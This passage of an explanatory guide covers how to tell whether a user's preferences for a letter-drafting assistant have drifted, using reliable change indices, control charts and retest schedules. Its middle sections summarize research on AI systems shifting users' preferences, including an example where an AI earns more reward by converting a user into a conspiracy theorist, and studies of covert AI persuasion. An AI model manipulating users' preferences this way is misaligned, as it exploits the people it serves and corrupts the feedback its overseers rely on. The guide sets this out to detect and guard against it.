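Fading memory could produce the same pattern, though. If Ana remembered half of her answers after two weeks and none after six months, her agreement could fall from 80% to 60% with no change in her preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues cite Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave essentially random answers, which suggests that many had no stable opinion.

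The direction of the reversals also helps distinguish a change of taste from forgetting. If 10 of the 12 late reversals went from the warmer letter to the curter one, a change of taste is more likely, since a split this lopsided would occur only about 4% of the time if both directions were equally likely. Ana can also repeat the items two weeks later. If the two recent rounds agree on about 80% of items, she is as consistent as before. If they agree on only 60%, her judgments have become less consistent, and refitting the model won't fix that.

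Suppose memory played no part and she is as consistent as ever. She then repeats her verdict 80% of the time where her preference is unchanged and 20% of the time where it has reversed. If a share c of her preferences has reversed,

agreement after six months = 0.80 − 0.60 × c

An agreement of 60% gives c = 1/3, although with so few items the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to two thirds. If reversals are equally likely on items the model got right and items it got wrong, its lead over guessing is multiplied by 1 − 2c, and its accuracy on these items would drop from 72% to about 57%.

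### The reliable change index

Clinicians have a similar problem when a patient's questionnaire score changes. The reliable change index (RCI) compares the change with what measurement error alone would produce. Peipert, Cella and Hays (2024), in *Significant individual change should be used as a lower bound*, give the formulas as

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

RCI = (later score − earlier score) / (√2 × SEM)

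SD is the standard deviation of people's scores at the start, and SEM, the standard error of measurement, is the typical error in one score. The √2 accounts for error in both scores. The original 1984 version left it out and so treated the first score as exact. A change is significant at the 5% level if the index is at least 1.96 in either direction.

Suppose Ana re-rates a draft from her first month on her Personal Questionnaire, and its score rises from 2.4 to 3.6, meaning it bothers her more. If scores in a comparison group have a standard deviation of 1.2 and a reliability of 0.80, the SEM is 0.54 and the index is 1.2/0.76, or 1.58, which is not significant. Peipert and colleagues accept cut-offs as low as 0.994 for some purposes, but suggest stricter ones for decisions about a single individual.

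They also cite a simulation in which the meaning of the same threshold depended on the measure's reliability and how many people had really changed. When half of the people had changed and the reliability was 0.90, a significant result meant a 97% probability of real change. When one person in ten had changed and the reliability was 0.70, the probability was 77%.

For Ana, the main weakness is that the error term comes from other people. *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index* (Chalmers and Campbell, 2025) reports that the usual index also assumes the same error across the whole scale, so the index tends to flag too many changes in the middle and too few at the ends.

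Ana can estimate the error from her own repeats instead. Suppose she rated 12 drafts twice, two weeks apart, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.5. The differences already contain the error from both ratings, so she doesn't need the √2. The rise of 1.2 points is 2.4 times the standard deviation, which is significant even with so few repeats. But if she remembered her first ratings, 0.5 underestimates the error.

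### A control chart for one person

The index compares two occasions, while a control chart can follow Ana's daily ratings of her drafts. Factories use such charts to notice when a machine has gone wrong. Smit, Schat and Ceulemans (2022), in *The Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Procedure for Detecting Changes*, adapt them to psychological data from one person. A baseline period establishes the person's normal range, and a running average then tracks new ratings:

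today's average = λ × today's rating + (1 − λ) × yesterday's average

lower limit = baseline mean − L × baseline SD × √(λ / (2 − λ))

The weight λ controls how quickly the average responds, and L controls how often it raises a false alarm. Schreuder, Schat and Ceulemans (2026), in *Detecting warning signs for psychopathology in real time while accounting for context*, use λ = 0.10 and L = 2.40, which gives a false alarm about once every 370 observations. For Ana, that is about a year and a half of working days.

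If Ana's ratings average 5.4 over a baseline of 28 working days, with a standard deviation of 0.6, the limit is 5.07. One bad day with a rating of 4.2 lowers the running average by only 0.12. If her ratings settle at 4.8, the running average falls below the limit on the eighth day. Smit and colleagues report good results from 28 baseline days with five ratings a day. Ana gives only one rating a day, so her limit will be less exact.

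On a chart, a change in Ana's work can look like a change in the model or in Ana herself. If she always rates replies to complaints lower, a month with more complaints will lower her average rating even though the model is as good as ever. Schreuder and colleagues address this by comparing each day with baseline days of the same kind. In their simulations of people at risk of depression, adjusting for bad events and weekends produced true alarms up to 16 observations earlier, without making false alarms noticeably more frequent. Ana could keep separate baselines for days with and without complaints.

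Hunter's reliability coefficient would suit the same daily ratings, and one version of it can vary from one occasion to the next.

### When Ana moves towards the model

An improved score on a retest can also be a reason for suspicion. Suppose the model matched Ana on 36 of the 50 original items and now matches her on 44. The model hasn't changed, so her choices must have moved towards its choices. She has read letters chosen by this model every working day and may have got used to them.

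Inconsistency alone would move about as many verdicts towards the model as away from it, roughly five each way if all items are equally hard. Here, ten moved towards it and two moved away, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Anyone looking only at the new score would conclude that the model had improved.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard alignment methods assume fixed preferences and so ignore the possibility that an AI will change them. In the paper's mathematical model, a person's evaluation of an action depends on their current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him one at first, but gains 100 for each one it shows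 him after he is converted. If it maximizes its total score, with each step scored by Bob's preferences at the time, its best strategy is to convert him, which puts it ahead from the third step.

Fitting a reward model once and never updating it avoids this incentive but leads to what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he supplies his preferences, the system will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to change his mind. Periodic retraining may not fix this, because a person whom the system has kept in one state may sincerely ask to stay there.

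Ana's assistant is less worrying than the system in the example. It picks each letter separately and does not plan how to change her, so any influence is likely to be a side effect. But refitting the model to her latest choices would create a loop in which the letters shape her taste and her later choices then make the letters look well chosen.

### Which Ana should decide?

If Ana preferred warm letters in spring and prefers curt ones in autumn, someone has to choose whose judgment counts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each. Four of them matter most for her:

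| Whose judgment counts | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Ana before she used the assistant | The assistant had not yet influenced her | She could never learn anything or change her mind |
| Ana now | She has more experience and has to live with the letters | An assistant that changed her would benefit from her approval |
| Ana after ideal reflection | She would be calm and fully informed | Nobody can consult her |
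| All of them, acting only where they agree | No version of Ana is worse off than without the assistant | There may be nothing left for the assistant to do |

Even the person's earlier judgment doesn't guarantee that she will stay the same or end up happy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him, but once he becomes a poet, he hates it.

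Defenders of the reflective standard can reply that it need not be perfect, since Ana can still check facts and take her time. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would reveal a single "true" preference, and suspect there may not be one. But their examples are small and invented, and they assume that the person's possible preferences are known. They prove that each objective can fail but don't estimate how often it would in practice. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having settled the question.

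As with the letter that offered extra time, a new fact is a better reason to favor Ana's later verdict than its date is. If she has learned that clients pay sooner after curt reminders, she would probably have preferred curt reminders earlier had she known. If her only reason is that she has seen many curt letters, her new taste isn't wrong, but it is weak evidence that the model was right about her all along. Ana decides which verdict stands, and for the kinds of letter she can't decide on, the assistant can offer one draft in each style.

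### How much influence to expect

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured covert influence in ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

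This is some reassurance for Ana, whose assistant isn't trying to persuade her. But the policy came up only occasionally, while she reads the assistant's letters every day, and she may hold her views on letters less firmly than her politics. If a 1-point shift meant a change in 1% of her choices, it would affect less than half an item out of 40, far too little for her retest to detect. A 21-point shift would affect about eight items, the same size as her drop.

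Open argument is the larger risk. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because they could supply more information faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. If Ana asks her assistant why curt letters are better, waiting a month before a retest would let some, but not all, of the effect fade.

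### Safeguards and a retest schedule

Four precautions make it easier to detect this kind of influence:

- **Judgments from before first use.** The developer keeps Ana's original verdicts, with dates, and a copy of the first model. Nobody overwrites them when the model is refitted.
- **Topics without personalization.** The general model continues to choose drafts for one or two kinds of letter, such as quotes. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with how preferences would have developed without the system, and nobody can observe an Ana who never used hers. If her taste shifts for reminders but not for quotes, the assistant is a likelier cause. A multiple-baseline design would strengthen the comparison, although any spillover from reminders to quotes would still hide part of the influence.
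- **No arguments during tests.** The assistant doesn't explain or defend a draft that Ana is about to judge.
- **Two tests after refitting.** The developer tests a new model on recent verdicts that it hasn't seen and on the original ones. If it gains on the recent verdicts but loses on the original ones, Ana decides whether she accepts the change.

Ana should fix the retest dates and triggers before she sees any results:

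| When | What Ana does | Time | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every working day | Rates the day's drafts from 1 to 7 | 1 minute | The running average crosses the control limit |
| Every three months | Judges 20 of the 40 repeated items, alternating halves | 1 h 20 min | She matches her first verdict on 12 or fewer |
| Every three months | Judges 20 new pairs | 1 h 20 min | The model matches her on 10 or fewer |
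| When the language model changes | Compares old and new drafts for 20 stored requests | 1 h 20 min | She prefers the old draft in 15 or more |
| When she takes on a new kind of work | Judges 20 pairs of that kind | 1 h 20 min | The model matches her on 10 or fewer |

If nothing has changed, each of the two checks run each quarter has about a 3% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is a little over one in five. The rate will be higher if her first results overstated her repeat agreement. If her true agreement is 65% instead of 80%, she will match 12 or fewer of the 20 old verdicts about 40% of the time. The checks can also miss real changes. If her agreement has fallen to 60%, a single 20-item check will detect the drop only 58% of the time.

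A trigger is therefore a reason to find the cause before refitting anything. Ana judges the other 20 repeated items and 30 of the stored pairs, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. If the cause is a new language model, refitting to her latest choices would needlessly replace a good record of her preferences.
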